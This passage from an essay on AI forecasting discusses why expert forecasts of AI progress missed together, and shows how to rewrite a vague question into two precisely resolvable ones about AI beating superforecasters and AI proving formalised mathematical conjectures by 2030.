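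Lists of misses also leave out forecasts that were right, and forecasters have not always underestimated AI. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an earlier expert survey on 32 milestones and judged its dates about right overall. Open Philanthropy found no clear pattern behind the biggest misses in an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus. Most of the tournament's questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

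Correlated error probably explains why so many forecasts failed together, so the long list of misses may reflect only two or three separate mistakes. It doesn't explain why the LEAP experts repeated the error in late 2025. Repeating it is consistent with a method that gives too much weight to the past, at least for test scores and mathematics. A stronger test would have the same people forecast the next milestones twice, once from past frequencies and once from recent trends, and register both forecasts before any outcomes are known.

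### Rewriting a vague question

The question "Will AI reason beyond humans by 2030?" is so vague that people would argue again in 2030 about what it meant. Mayland warns that if a question is badly defined, 100 people may forecast 100 different questions. The better-defined version below covers forecasting.

> By 31 December 2030, will an AI system get a significantly better Brier score than a team of superforecasters? An organisation with no stake in either side draws at least 1,000 yes-or-no questions by a published method and names the competing system before the first question opens. At least 20 superforecasters work together without language models. Both sides answer on the same days and cannot see market prices. The answer is Yes if the system's score is better and the 95% interval for the difference, allowing for related questions, excludes zero. Only the first completed contest counts.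 If nobody completes one in time, the question is void.

Counting only the first contest prevents developers from repeating it until they win by luck. Without annulment, a No could also mean that AI was good enough but nobody paid for the test.

A separate question covers unsolved problems.

> By 31 December 2030, will one AI system prove or disprove at least 25 of 50 conjectures on a list published on 1 January 2027? Each conjecture must have been in print for at least 20 years, and three specialists must have confirmed that its Lean statement is correct and that they know of no solution. The system receives only the statements and one set of general instructions, which the developer publishes along with every attempt. It may use up to $10,000 of computing per conjecture. Two independent proof-checkers must accept each proof, with no added axioms. If anyone else solves a conjecture first,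 the organisers replace it with one from a reserve list published on the same day as the main list.

The threshold of 25 is well above the success rates of 3 to 9% reported in 2026, so forecasters can reasonably disagree about it. The question avoids the Clay Institute's two-year wait and its prize rules, which do not mention AI, according to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

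A vote by experts in 2030 would be simpler, but forecasters would then be predicting the experts' opinion. An 80% forecast would mean an 80% chance that most of the panel will say AI has passed humans. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how the institute had presented a question of this kind.

The writer can test the wording on past cases. Under the second question, the Riemann proof would not count because a mathematician steered the work. The Navier–Stokes proof would not count either, because OpenAI's staff passed ideas between groups of agents and spent millions of dollars. Anyone who thinks those proofs should count would need to loosen the rules before the forecasters answer.
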